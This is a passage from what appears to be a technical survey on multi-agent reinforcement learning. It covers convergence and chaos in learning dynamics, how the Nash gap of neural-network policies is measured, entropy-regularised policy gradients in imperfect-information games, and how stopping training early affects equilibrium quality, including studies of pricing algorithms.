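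Simulations broadly supported the theory but had to be small, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. With five players, Sanders and colleagues could simulate only four actions each, and the results matched the theory less closely. They classed any run that had not settled or repeated itself within 500,000 steps as chaotic, although some runs look chaotic for a long time before they settle.

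Their result assumes that every player affects every other. In *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025), Leonte, Hussain and colleagues study networks in which each player plays the same two-player game with each of its neighbours. They proved that learning converges to a unique point from any start if every player's exploration rate exceeds $\delta\rho$. Here $\delta$ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide (it is zero if each pair plays a zero-sum game), and $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. On a ring $\rho$ is 2 for any number of players, but if 200 players are all linked to one another it is 199. In simulations of sparse networks, learning converged even with 200 players. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) likewise reports that adding players to a ring does not make convergence less likely, while dense networks produce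 cycles and chaos even with few players.

More players can also make good outcomes unstable. Geng, Chen and colleagues studied groups whose contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in a good state or 1.2 in a poor one, then shared among the members. Full cooperation is stable only in groups of four or fewer, even if players value the future almost as much as the present.

### Small batches, long memories and neural networks

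Real learners use limited batches, and the resulting noise can move them between outcomes that are stable in the noise-free equations. Geng, Chen and colleagues simulated the two-state dilemma with the payoffs used above, $\gamma = 0.999$ and batches of 64 moves. Always defecting is one such stable outcome, but players who started there consistently learned to cooperate. In a stag hunt, the rate of escape from mutual defection fell exponentially with the batch size $B$, roughly like $e^{-0.6B}$ for their payoffs.

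Small batches can also change the dynamics. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, note that the usual equations match simulations only for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 moves. Ordinary Q-learning updates after every move, and only for the action just played, so estimates for rarely used actions become outdated. In a one-state prisoner's dilemma, the usual equations don't contain $\gamma$, but in the corrected model raising $\gamma$ turned a stable outcome into a limit cycle. Players in the corrected model could also appear to cooperate for long periods before defecting. The correction covers only games with one state.

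When players remember past rounds, the learning behaviour soon has too many dimensions to map. If each of two players has $m$ actions and remembers the last $n$ rounds, a policy consists of $(m-1)m^{2n}$ numbers. With two actions, that is 4 numbers for one round of memory, 64 for three and more than a million for ten. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a form of gradient ascent still follows a replicator equation in such games. They then added one round of memory to matching pennies. The only equilibrium is still to play 50:50 after every history, so equilibrium play doesn't depend on memory. Without memory, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, but with memory they moved away from it and spent longer and longer near deterministic policies. Two runs that differed by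 0.001 in one starting probability eventually separated.

Neural networks break the assumption, built into tabular policies, that a player can change its behaviour in one state without changing it in others. The same weights determine a network's behaviour in many states, so an update after one observation also changes its response to others. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues chose tables to avoid this, since the equations for a network would depend on its architecture. Their map of the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not show which of the three outcomes two neural networks would reach from the same starting behaviour.

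## Experiments with neural-network policies

When the policies are large neural networks, nobody can map the learning dynamics or calculate an equilibrium in advance, so researchers train the networks and then try to measure how far the final policies are from one.

### Measuring the Nash gap

Papers on neural-network policies seldom report the Nash gap, the largest gain any one player can get by deviating. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, add up all the players' gains, as Martin and Sandholm do, but call the sum NashConv. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, report half of this sum as exploitability for two-player zero-sum games. It equals the average winnings of an opponent who plays a best response and takes each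 seat half the time. With two players, the Nash gap is between one and two times the exploitability.

A player's best response can be calculated exactly if a computer can list every information state, meaning each possible record of what a player has seen and done up to some point. While the other players' policies stay fixed, their moves are another source of chance for the deviating player. For each action at an information state, a program adds up the payoffs over all the hidden situations that fit that state, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players produce them. It picks the best action at the player's last decisions, then uses those values to choose at earlier decisions, back to the start of the game.

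One pass is enough to find the best deviation if the player remembers everything, because its own earlier moves are then the same in every hidden situation that fits an information state and so don't change the relative weights of those situations. If the player forgets, its earlier moves can change these weights, and finding the best deviation is a hard problem again.

Leduc poker, a six-card game that was the standard test for years, has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a program that handles games with up to 27 million information states, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

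In larger games, researchers have to train a new network against the frozen policies, which gives only a lower bound on the true gain. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, train ten new networks for each seat for 3,000 gradient steps, evaluate each over 100,000 games and keep the highest gain. They warn that these figures are comparable only between methods tested with the same training budget.

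Even with equal budgets, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose policy A has a true gap of 0.3 and policy B has a true gap of 0.5, but B's weakness is harder to find. If training the new networks uncovers all of A's gap but only half of B's, the measured gaps are 0.3 and 0.25, and B looks better.

Learning curves can't replace these tests. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy playing against a copy of itself scores 0 on average whether it always plays rock or mixes evenly, but its exploitability is 1 if it always plays rock and 0 if it mixes evenly. Matches between trained policies can also mislead, because a policy may match or beat every available opponent and still have a weakness that none of them exploits. In Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, Holeček and Lisý's method produced players with a much smaller measured gap than the baselines, but they won no more often against those baselines.

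### Policy gradients in two-player zero-sum games

In 2018, Srinivasan and colleagues tested neural-network policy gradients by this standard in Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker. They compared several actor-critic rules with neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains a best reply to its opponent's average past behaviour. In two-player Leduc, fictitious self-play improved faster at first, but the actor-critic rules eventually came about as close to equilibrium. They did so with their latest policy, whereas fictitious self-play needs an average policy and a large store of past play to train it.

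Srinivasan and colleagues' theoretical results were weaker than their experimental ones. They later corrected their theorems, and the corrected bounds contain an error term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They therefore state that their update rules may not converge to an equilibrium.

Many researchers went on to treat plain policy gradients as a weak baseline for games with hidden information, and built specialised algorithms instead. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the baselines had simply run with poor settings. They started from magnetic mirror descent, a policy gradient method that had done well in such games. At each information state, it moves from the current policy $\pi_t$ to the policy $\pi$ that maximises

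$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[q(a)\right] - \alpha\, D(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D(\pi, \pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two policies are. The $\alpha$ term pulls the policy towards a fixed target $\rho$, and the last term limits the size of the step. If $\rho$ is the uniform policy, the $\alpha$ term acts like an entropy bonus. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common general-purpose method, also has an entropy bonus and a limit on each step, so Rudolph and colleagues expected it to do equally well.

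They tested seven algorithms in five two-player zero-sum games. One was Liar's Dice, in which each player hides two five-sided dice. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds to reduce the effect of lucky runs. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

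The three generic methods (PPO, a variant of it and magnetic mirror descent) had about the same exploitability overall, lower than that of any specialised method. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics, an algorithm developed for the board game Stratego, came close in some games. A method that trains best replies to mixtures of earlier policies did much worse. In each of the four board games, its median setting had an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, so an opponent playing the best reply to it would win almost every game.

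Part of this weakness may not come from neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best replies and a separate table entry for every information state. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the four board games. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard way to solve poker, got close to zero in table form, but its neural version was the least competitive of all, so its difficulty seems to come from the adaptation to networks.

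The winning networks were also not close to equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.20 in the harder version of hidden-piece Hex, where the best table-based solvers reached about 0.001. Hex has no draws, so an exploitability of 0.20 means a well-prepared opponent wins about 60% of games.

Low entropy coefficients seem to explain much of the earlier pessimism about PPO. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, in games where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but seven popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with those defaults would probably have concluded that it fails in such games. The convergence theorems for two-player zero-sum games also rely on regularisation, though they assume step sizes and updates that these runs did not use.

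Rudolph and colleagues say that their results support the hypothesis but don't establish it. Four of the five games are much alike, and they tested only one algorithm from each specialised approach. Early tests also suggested that every algorithm would keep improving beyond 10 million steps.

### The gap that a fixed bonus leaves

With a fixed entropy bonus, as in Liu and colleagues' theorem, the players settle away from the true equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý point out that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed target is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. Their policies' exploitability therefore stays above zero however long the players train.

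A small game shows roughly how large the error from the entropy bonus is. Player 1 earns 3 if both players choose heads, 1 if both choose tails and 0 otherwise, and player 2 loses the same amount. In equilibrium, each chooses heads 25% of the time. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, player 1 settles at 28% and player 2 at 23%, and the exploitability is 0.027. With a coefficient of 0.05, the exploitability is 0.014. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is a poor test of this error because its equilibrium is already uniform, so the bonus doesn't shift it.

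One remedy is to shrink the bonus during training. Another is to move the target. Regularised Nash dynamics periodically replaces the target with the current policy, much like the rounds that Lu and colleagues used. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, move it continuously. They keep a second set of network weights, $\bar\theta$, which is a running average of the current weights $\theta$:

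$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-c)\,\bar\theta + c\,\theta.$$

A penalty then pulls the current policy towards the policy that the averaged weights produce. Once the two policies agree, the penalty has no gradient, so it can't hold the players away from an equilibrium. (Their version may also include a small ordinary entropy bonus, which can.)

The moving target has a further advantage in games with many useless actions. An entropy bonus encourages all actions equally, including those no sensible player would use. To test this, Maidment and colleagues took three small two-player zero-sum games and made two harder versions of each. In one, players can also forfeit, which is worse than any normal result. In the other, they must walk across a small grid to reach the square for their chosen action, and they forfeit if they don't arrive in time. In the grid version of biased rock-paper-scissors, a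 player who moves at random forfeits at least 97% of the time.

The table gives the average exploitability over 24 runs in five of the nine versions. The two entropy columns differ in how the bonus changes during training.

| Game | Entropy bonus, linear schedule | Entropy bonus, power-law schedule | Running-average target, current policy | Running-average target, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
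| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Same, with forfeits | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Same, on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel with four cards | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Same, on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

In plain biased rock-paper-scissors, the methods did not differ significantly. In each of the other eight versions, at least one of the two running-average policies had the lowest exploitability by a significant margin. On the grid, the entropy bonus at first kept players forfeiting. Once it was weak enough for them to walk to a square, it was too weak to make them mix their actions, and their play became nearly deterministic. With the power-law schedule, the 24 runs ended far from equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.500 and almost no variation between runs.

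These figures come from unusually thorough tuning. Maidment and colleagues tried 700 settings for each method in each game and chose the one with the lowest exact exploitability. Settings can't be chosen this way in games too large for exploitability to be computed exactly.

Holeček and Lisý's experiments suggest that the permanent gap matters more in some games than in others. Their system learns a simulator of the game from real play, then trains both players largely on simulated games. In 13-card Goofspiel, where they could only estimate NashConv with trained deviators, magnetic mirror descent levelled off, with estimates of 0.83, 0.74 and 0.73 at three checkpoints. Regularised Nash dynamics kept improving, from 0.74 to 0.45 to 0.36, and reached 0.17 when it also trained in the simulator. In Battleship on a 5 × 5 board, however, magnetic mirror descent was ahead at every checkpoint. A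 method with a permanent gap can still be the better choice if training is too short for the gap to matter.

### Several players with mixed interests

Few experiments try to measure a Nash gap when interests are mixed. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *NePPO*, do so for a method that looks for a potential function, even in games that don't have an exact one. They illustrate the idea with a fully observed two-player game. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

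| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| $A_2$ | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

The only equilibrium is $(A_1, B_1)$, with a total payoff of 2. A common approach is to train all players on their average reward, as Kalanther and colleagues' version of multi-agent PPO does. This leads to $(A_2, B_1)$, which has a higher total payoff of 2.25 but is not an equilibrium. Its Nash gap is 0.5 because player 1 would gain by switching to $A_1$.

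NePPO also gives the players a common objective $\Phi$, but it adjusts $\Phi$ during training. Let $\pi$ be an equilibrium of the team game in which everybody receives $\Phi$, and let $\pi_i'$ be player $i$'s best reply to $\pi$ under its real payoffs. The method tries to make the following quantity small for every player:

$$F_i = \left[\Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})\right] - \left[J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})\right].$$

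The first bracket is never negative, since no player can raise $\Phi$ by deviating alone from an equilibrium of the team game. Player $i$'s real gain from deviating is therefore at most $F_i$. If every $F_i$ is at most $\alpha$, then $\pi$ is an $\alpha$-Nash equilibrium of the original game, whether or not that game has a potential function.

At each step, the method changes the parameters of $\Phi$ slightly in two opposite directions, partly retrains the team and the best replies for each change, and moves towards the better of the two. In the example, $\Phi$ is a weighted sum of the two payoffs. Any weight on player 1 between 0.6 and 1 makes $(A_1, B_1)$ the best team outcome, and the method settled at about 0.75.

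Kalanther and colleagues also tried a family of two-player games that runs from this example to matching pennies. In three of the games between these extremes, the only equilibrium is randomised. Independent PPO, in which each player learns from its own reward, cycled in these three games, while NePPO ended with a Nash gap of 0.03 to 0.05. This result is less impressive than it looks because $\Phi$ in these tests is a smooth function whose peak can lie at any pair of strategies. The method in effect searches over pairs of strategies for one with a small gap, which is feasible when each strategy is a single number.

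The main test is a six-player game in which some players collect food and avoid capture while the others chase them. The players have only partial views, but a lead chaser sees all its targets and can message the other chasers. Kalanther and colleagues estimated the Nash gap by training a PPO best reply for each player against the other players' frozen policies. The largest gain any player made by switching to its best reply was 11.14 for NePPO, 23.90 for independent PPO and 51.78 for multi-agent PPO.

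These figures are evidence of progress, but they are lower bounds, and each method has only one figure, with no measure of variation across runs. NePPO also uses PPO best replies during training, so it may learn to resist the kind of deviation that PPO finds, and the final test would not detect other weaknesses. A gain of 11.14 is still well above the zero gain of an exact equilibrium. Kalanther and colleagues have no proof that the training converges.

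*MPOGames* (Drews et al., 2022) deals with a different kind of hidden information and uses a planner rather than a trained network. Two cars must merge into one lane. Each sees the other's position and speed, but the planning car doesn't know whether the other car is following the equilibrium in which the planning car goes first or the one in which the other car does. The planner computes an approximate equilibrium for each hypothesis, updates the probability of each from the other car's movements, and chooses the control with the lowest expected cost over both. The method assumes that the other car has already settled on one equilibrium and that the planner knows both cars' costs.

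A one-step example shows the effect of planning under both hypotheses. Player 2 moves to a point near −1 or +1, with a slight preference for +1, and player 1 wants to be close to player 2. A planner that considers only one equilibrium aims for about +0.55 or −0.55. So and colleagues' planner assigns probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 to the two sides and stays near 0, close to the exact solution with an entropy bonus.

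Success in merging stood in for the Nash gap. So and colleagues ran ten trials for each pairing of strategies with one-tenth-scale cars:

- When both cars planned to yield, none of the trials succeeded, and the failures came from both cars stopping before the merge.
- When both planned to go first, 20% succeeded, and some of the others ended in collisions.
- When one planned to yield and the other to go first, every trial succeeded.
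- When at least one car inferred the other's intention, every trial succeeded.

The full planner and a simpler one that acts only on the more likely hypothesis both had a 100% success rate, so that metric can't distinguish them. The simpler planner kept switching between hypotheses and accelerated jerkily, while the full planner drove smoothly. Neither result measures how much a car could gain by deviating.

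### Exact measurements and mixed interests

The experiments with the best measurements are not general-sum, and the general-sum experiments have poor measurements.

| Experiment | Players | Hidden information | Interests | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 2 (Leduc results above) | Cards | Opposed | NashConv |
| Rudolph and colleagues | 2 | Dice or pieces | Opposed | Exact exploitability |
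| Maidment and colleagues | 2 | Cards or simultaneous moves | Opposed | Exact exploitability |
| Holeček and Lisý | 2 | Cards, pieces, ships or simultaneous moves | Opposed | Exact in three games, trained deviators in two |
| Kalanther and colleagues | 6 | Partial views of the others | Mixed | Trained deviators |
| So and colleagues | 2 | The other car's intended equilibrium | Mixed | Successful merges, smoothness |

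Other mixed-interest tests, such as the merging and basketball games of Li and colleagues, report total reward, which can rise as players move away from an equilibrium. A flat learning curve is also weak evidence of an equilibrium. Many training programs gradually reduce the learning rate to zero, as Srinivasan and colleagues did, so the policies stop changing whether or not they have reached one.

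The Nash gap can be computed exactly for any payoffs and any number of players, even when the players' interests aren't opposed. The backward calculation uses only the deviating player's own payoffs and treats everyone else as chance. One could give the hidden-piece board games a small shared bonus, for example for finishing quickly, and computing the Nash gap would take about as long as before. Adding players would take more computation, because the number of possible histories grows quickly.

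A measured gap would still be less informative than in a zero-sum game. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies from separate runs can be combined into a new equilibrium, so a policy with low exploitability is safe against any opponent. In a general-sum game, the gap describes only the particular group of policies measured. For example, two cars that both plan to yield are each following their part of a different equilibrium, but together they block the road.

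## What stopping the training early does

Most training runs with neural networks end because the budget runs out, not because the policies have settled. The quality of the final policies then depends on whether they were approaching an equilibrium, circling one, or passing near one on the way elsewhere when training stopped. In small games, one can calculate the whole learning path and see how much the stopping point matters.

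### Stopping on the way to an equilibrium

If gradient play converges, stopping it early gives an approximate equilibrium, and one can often bound the error. In the opposite-sign game with $b = 3$, at the point $(x, y)$, player 1 can gain $\tfrac12(x+3y)^2$ by deviating and player 2 can gain $\tfrac12(y-3x)^2$. These gains add up to $5(x^2+y^2)$, so the Nash gap is at most five times the squared distance from equilibrium. With steps of size 0.1, the squared distance falls by 10% a round, so players who start at distance 1 have a gap below 0.05 after 44 or more rounds.

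Near an equilibrium in the interior of the permitted range, the gap shrinks with the square of the distance to the equilibrium, because the slope of each player's payoff in its own parameters is zero there. A run that gets ten times closer has a gap about a hundred times smaller. Near a strict equilibrium in a corner, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the distance.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* that, in one-shot potential games, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$. Halving the gap makes this bound about four times as large. The theorem covers mirror descent, a family of rules that includes gradient play, and each player may use a different rule from the family.

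Even in a potential game, the Nash gap can grow after it has been small. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If both choose A with probability $\tfrac12 + d$, the Nash gap is $d(1-2d)$. If they start at $d = 0.01$ and take gradient steps of size 0.1, $d$ grows by 20% a round until both always choose A. The gap rises from about 0.01 to about 0.125 around round 18, then falls to zero by round 22. Stopping at round 18 gives policies much farther from equilibrium than the starting ones, even though the players' payoff has risen every round.

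### Stopping in the middle of a cycle

In the game with costs $xy$ and $-xy$, players who take tiny gradient steps circle the equilibrium forever. This game is matching pennies when $x$ and $y$ are each player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails. If the players start at distance 0.5 from the equilibrium, the Nash gap varies between 0.34 and 0.55 along the circle, so the stopping time affects the gap, but no stopping time gives an equilibrium.

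With larger steps the players spiral outwards, so stopping later is worse on average. At step size 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.005 each round, reaching 1.64 times the original distance after 100 rounds. Garrido-Merchán describes a remedy that takes little extra computation, the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, measures its gradient there, and applies that gradient from its original position. In this game, the distance is then multiplied by 0.995 each round, falling to 0.61 times the original after 100 rounds.

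### Passing near an unstable equilibrium

An unstable equilibrium can attract a run for a while and then repel it. The same-sign game with $b = 1.5$, whose equilibrium is a strict saddle, shows the whole sequence. In continuous time, which approximates small steps, the players follow

$$\dot x = -(x + 1.5y), \qquad \dot y = -(y + 1.5x).$$

The sum $x + y$ shrinks at rate 2.5 and the difference $x - y$ grows at rate 0.5. From the starting point $(1, 0.9)$, the distance to the equilibrium is therefore

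$$D(t) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\left(1.9^2 e^{-5t} + 0.1^2 e^{t}\right)}.$$

| Time | Distance to equilibrium | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.0035 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 3.86 | 0.93 |

The players are closest to the equilibrium at time 1.25, and the distance then grows without limit. The gap is smallest later, at time 2.05, because players displaced along the repelling direction have little to gain from deviating. With steps of size 0.01, the gap is below 0.01 from about step 130 to step 346. Stopping in that window gives a good approximate equilibrium, which the players would lose with further training.

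How close a run gets to the equilibrium depends on where it starts. From $(1, 0)$, the distance falls only from 1 to 0.89 before it grows. Staying near the equilibrium is also not in the players' interest in this game, since both have lower costs far from it.

The extragradient method doesn't help here. At step size 0.1, it multiplies displacement along the repelling direction by 1.0525 each round, slightly more than the 1.05 of ordinary steps. Looking further ahead can help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a form of opponent shaping in which an extra learner, the manipulator, anticipates several future updates by the other players. In a matrix game, a longer look-ahead made learning settle on an equal mixture of two actions, even though that equilibrium is unstable. Such a method removes the need to stop at the right moment but requires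 a model of how the other players learn.

### Guarantees for someone who has to stop

A convergence theorem may be about different things. Let $\pi^t$ be the policies at round $t$ and $f(T)$ a bound that shrinks as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*, distinguish three guarantees:

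- **Last iterate:** $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^T) \le f(T)$. Whoever stops at round $T$ can use the policies they have.
- **Random iterate:** $\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{Gap}(\pi^t) \le f(T)$. A round drawn at random from the run has a small gap on average.
- **Best iterate:** $\min_t \mathrm{Gap}(\pi^t) \le f(T)$. Some round has a small gap, but the theorem doesn't identify it.

In two-player zero-sum matrix games, a version of gradient play that corrects each step using the previous gradient has bounds of order $1/\sqrt T$ on the best, average and last-round gaps. Cai and colleagues show that the three guarantees differ for optimistic multiplicative weights, which applies softmax to accumulated payoffs and counts the latest payoff twice. In games where each player has two actions and the equilibrium uses all of them, the best gap is at most of order $T^{-1/6}$, so halving it may take 64 times as many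 rounds. They prove that no bound on the average gap that covers all these games can shrink faster than $1/\log T$. Ignoring constants, reaching an average gap of 0.05 could then require $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, rounds. No shrinking bound on the last-round gap covers all these games.

The hard cases are games in which one player should use one of its actions only rarely, with a probability of about $\delta$. In these games, the rule's gap stays large for a block of roughly $1/\delta$ consecutive rounds. The policies eventually converge in any single game, but someone who trains for a fixed number of rounds without knowing $\delta$ can't tell whether the run will end during that block.

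An averaged bound such as Yang and Doan's applies to the policies from a randomly chosen round, but their algorithm returns the final policies. Using the guarantee would require saving the policies from every round and drawing one round at random. At least half of the rounds have a gap of at most twice the average. Ten rounds drawn at random therefore include at least one such round with a probability of more than 99.9%, but finding it means measuring the gap ten times.

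More rounds also reduce only part of the error. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* bounds the average gap when players learn from samples by a sum of four terms:

$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt T} + C_2\gamma^H + \frac{C_3}{\sqrt{M\alpha}} + C_4\alpha.$$

Here $H$ is the length of each sampled stretch of play, $M$ is the amount of sampling per round, and $\alpha$ is the probability of exploring. Only the first term falls as training continues. More exploration reduces the noise in the third term but increases the fourth. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the sum of these two terms shrinks like $M^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many samples per round. Once the first term is small compared with the others, further training barely reduces the total.

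The gap of the average iterate, which is the averaged policy, differs from the average of the gaps at each step. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from matching pennies in which each player always plays its best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. After 20,000 steps, each player has chosen heads 50.25% of the time, so the averaged policies are almost an equilibrium. But at every step the current policy plays one action with certainty, which an opponent can exploit completely.

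Averaging the policies works here because the game is zero-sum. With general payoffs, the average can be as far from equilibrium as the final policies, and it was not an equilibrium in the linear-quadratic games with limit cycles. Averaging also doesn't stop players from leaving a saddle. In the same-sign game, the average of the policies up to time 8 is about 0.95 away from the equilibrium.

Limited memory may also prevent a player from using the average of its policies from training. To play an average of several policies over a game with many moves, a player generally has to draw one at the start and keep to it. A player without memory can't do this, as the two-turn game showed.

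Anagnostides and colleagues explain why we can't expect a last-iterate guarantee for all games. Many learning rules ensure that, over time, a player does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. If all players use such rules and their strategies converge, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium, so fast convergence in every game would contradict the hardness results for computing equilibria. They also found that, in one-shot games, optimistic mirror descent either comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium or earns the players a higher total payoff than the worst-case guarantee known as the robust price of anarchy.

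### Learning that only looks finished

Goll and colleagues trained two Q-learners on the one-state prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example. In one run, the players started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost always, and kept doing so for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and after another long phase the players entered an endless oscillation. In another run, which started at 0.5 and 0.48, the players spent about 70,000 steps in a steady phase without mutual cooperation before the oscillation began.

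These phases are metastable, meaning they last very long but are not permanent. They arise because Q-learning updates only the value of the action just played. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value of cooperating settles near $3/(1-0.8) = 15$. Defecting against a cooperator would be worth 17, but the players have hardly tried it and still rate it much lower. If the two estimates are 10 points apart, a player defects about once in 22,000 rounds, and each defection moves the estimate only 1% of the way toward the new evidence. When Goll and colleagues started all estimates at 25, the highest possible value, the metastable phases did not occur.

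After a million steps of the first run, the players are cooperating but are not at a Nash equilibrium. They have no memory and so can't punish a defector, and either could gain 2 points a round by defecting. The Nash gap is at its maximum for this game. But the returns are steady and three times as high as at the equilibrium, so someone who stopped the run there would report that the players had learned to cooperate.

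Gradient play can also have long plateaus, though not through the same mechanism as Q-learning. Suppose both players start by cooperating with probability 0.999 and follow exact gradients with steps of size 0.01. If they adjust the probability directly, it falls to one half within about 30 steps, but if they adjust the input to a softmax, as neural networks do, this takes about 51,000 steps. A softmax policy that is nearly certain has almost no gradient, so the plateau lasts longer the closer the starting probability is to 1. At 0.9999 it lasts about ten times as long.

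Time to convergence matters in practice in research on whether pricing algorithms learn to collude. In the standard simulation, two firms repeatedly set prices, see each other's last prices and earn their own profits. Earlier Q-learning studies needed about a million periods to converge, which is more than a century if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, which trains a policy network and a value network with an entropy bonus, and ran 100 simulations. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. By 50,000 periods, or almost six years of hourly prices, average profits were about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

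Frick also tested policies saved at different points in training, and is one of the few studies to bear directly on early stopping. In each test, one firm switched for a single period to its best immediate reply and then returned to its learned policy. These deviations were unprofitable in 41% of cases after 10,000 periods, 29% after 30,000 and 36% after 50,000. The 95% intervals overlap, so longer training did not clearly bring the firms closer to an equilibrium. Longer training did change prices, which were nearly competitive at 10,000 periods. Most of the profitable deviations gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent.

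The test covers only one kind of deviation, so it can miss larger gains. Frick checked some alternatives and found that 83% of the deviations that were unprofitable for one period were also unprofitable when the firm repeated them for five periods.

Soft actor-critic differs from plain gradient play mainly because it learns from stored data, some of it from periods when the rival had a different policy. The number of periods is therefore a poor guide to how long gradient play would take. The setting is otherwise close to gradient play, because the firms learn independently from estimated gradients, with separate profits and a one-period memory. A side experiment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is closer. PPO reached more than 80% of the possible profit gain in around 5,000 periods, but by always charging high prices, without punishing a rival that undercut them. Anyone who judged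 this run by profits would stop training early and keep policies that are easy to exploit.

Designers often make learners explore less over time, which can fix their policies wherever they happen to be. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) studied Q-learning firms that experiment for a fixed period and then always choose the price they rate highest. They proved that, with positive probability, the firms lock in a high price when experimentation ends because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. The same mechanism can lock in the competitive price. If the firms charge the high price regardless of their rivals' past prices, their policies are generally not an equilibrium, even though they no longer change.

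*Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) compares two noisy learning rules for potential games. Under both rules, one player at a time revises its action. In log-linear learning the player compares all its actions, and in Metropolis learning it compares its current action with one random alternative. Both rules spend the same share of time at each combination of actions in the long run, but they behave differently before then. Under a condition given in the paper, log-linear learning is expected to reach some equilibrium sooner, while Metropolis learning has lower barriers to leaving a group of states that traps both rules. The better rule can therefore depend on when training stops.

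They also show how long such traps can last. The expected time to leave is of order $e^{H/\tau}$, where $H$ is the barrier's height and $\tau$ is the noise level. With a barrier of 1 and noise of 0.1, that is about 22,000 steps, and with noise of 0.05 it is nearly 500 million. Neither rule uses gradients, but gradient play with noisy estimates can also get stuck near an equilibrium for a long time before leaving, so a theorem about its long-run behaviour may be a poor guide to a run of ordinary length.

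### Choosing when to stop

Four signals are in common use or easy to compute: the size of the gradients, the returns, the change in the policies and the Nash gap. A limit cycle shows the weakness of returns most clearly. Garrido-Merchán follows two rock-paper-scissors players who share the same policy, start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and learn by the replicator equation. The product of the three probabilities stays at 0.035, so the policies follow a closed loop. By symmetry, both players earn exactly zero on average at every moment, so the return curve is flat, but the Nash gap moves between 0.08 and 0.16 and never reaches zero.

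In other games the returns do oscillate in a cycle, but the usual ways of reporting them hide it. A moving average over a window longer than one cycle flattens the curve, and so does averaging many runs that are at different points in the cycle.

The table compares the four signals in this game and in two earlier examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players have softmax policies and cooperate with probability 0.999.

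| Stop when | Rock-paper-scissors cycle | Pass near the saddle ($b = 1.5$) | Plateau in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients are small | Keeps training | Stops near equilibrium or never, depending on the threshold | Stops with a gap of 2 |
| Returns are flat | Stops with a gap of 0.08 to 0.16 | Probably stops near equilibrium | Stops with a gap of 2 |
| Policies barely change | Keeps training | Same as for small gradients | Stops with a gap of 2 |
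| Nash gap is below 0.01 | Keeps training | Stops near equilibrium | Keeps training |

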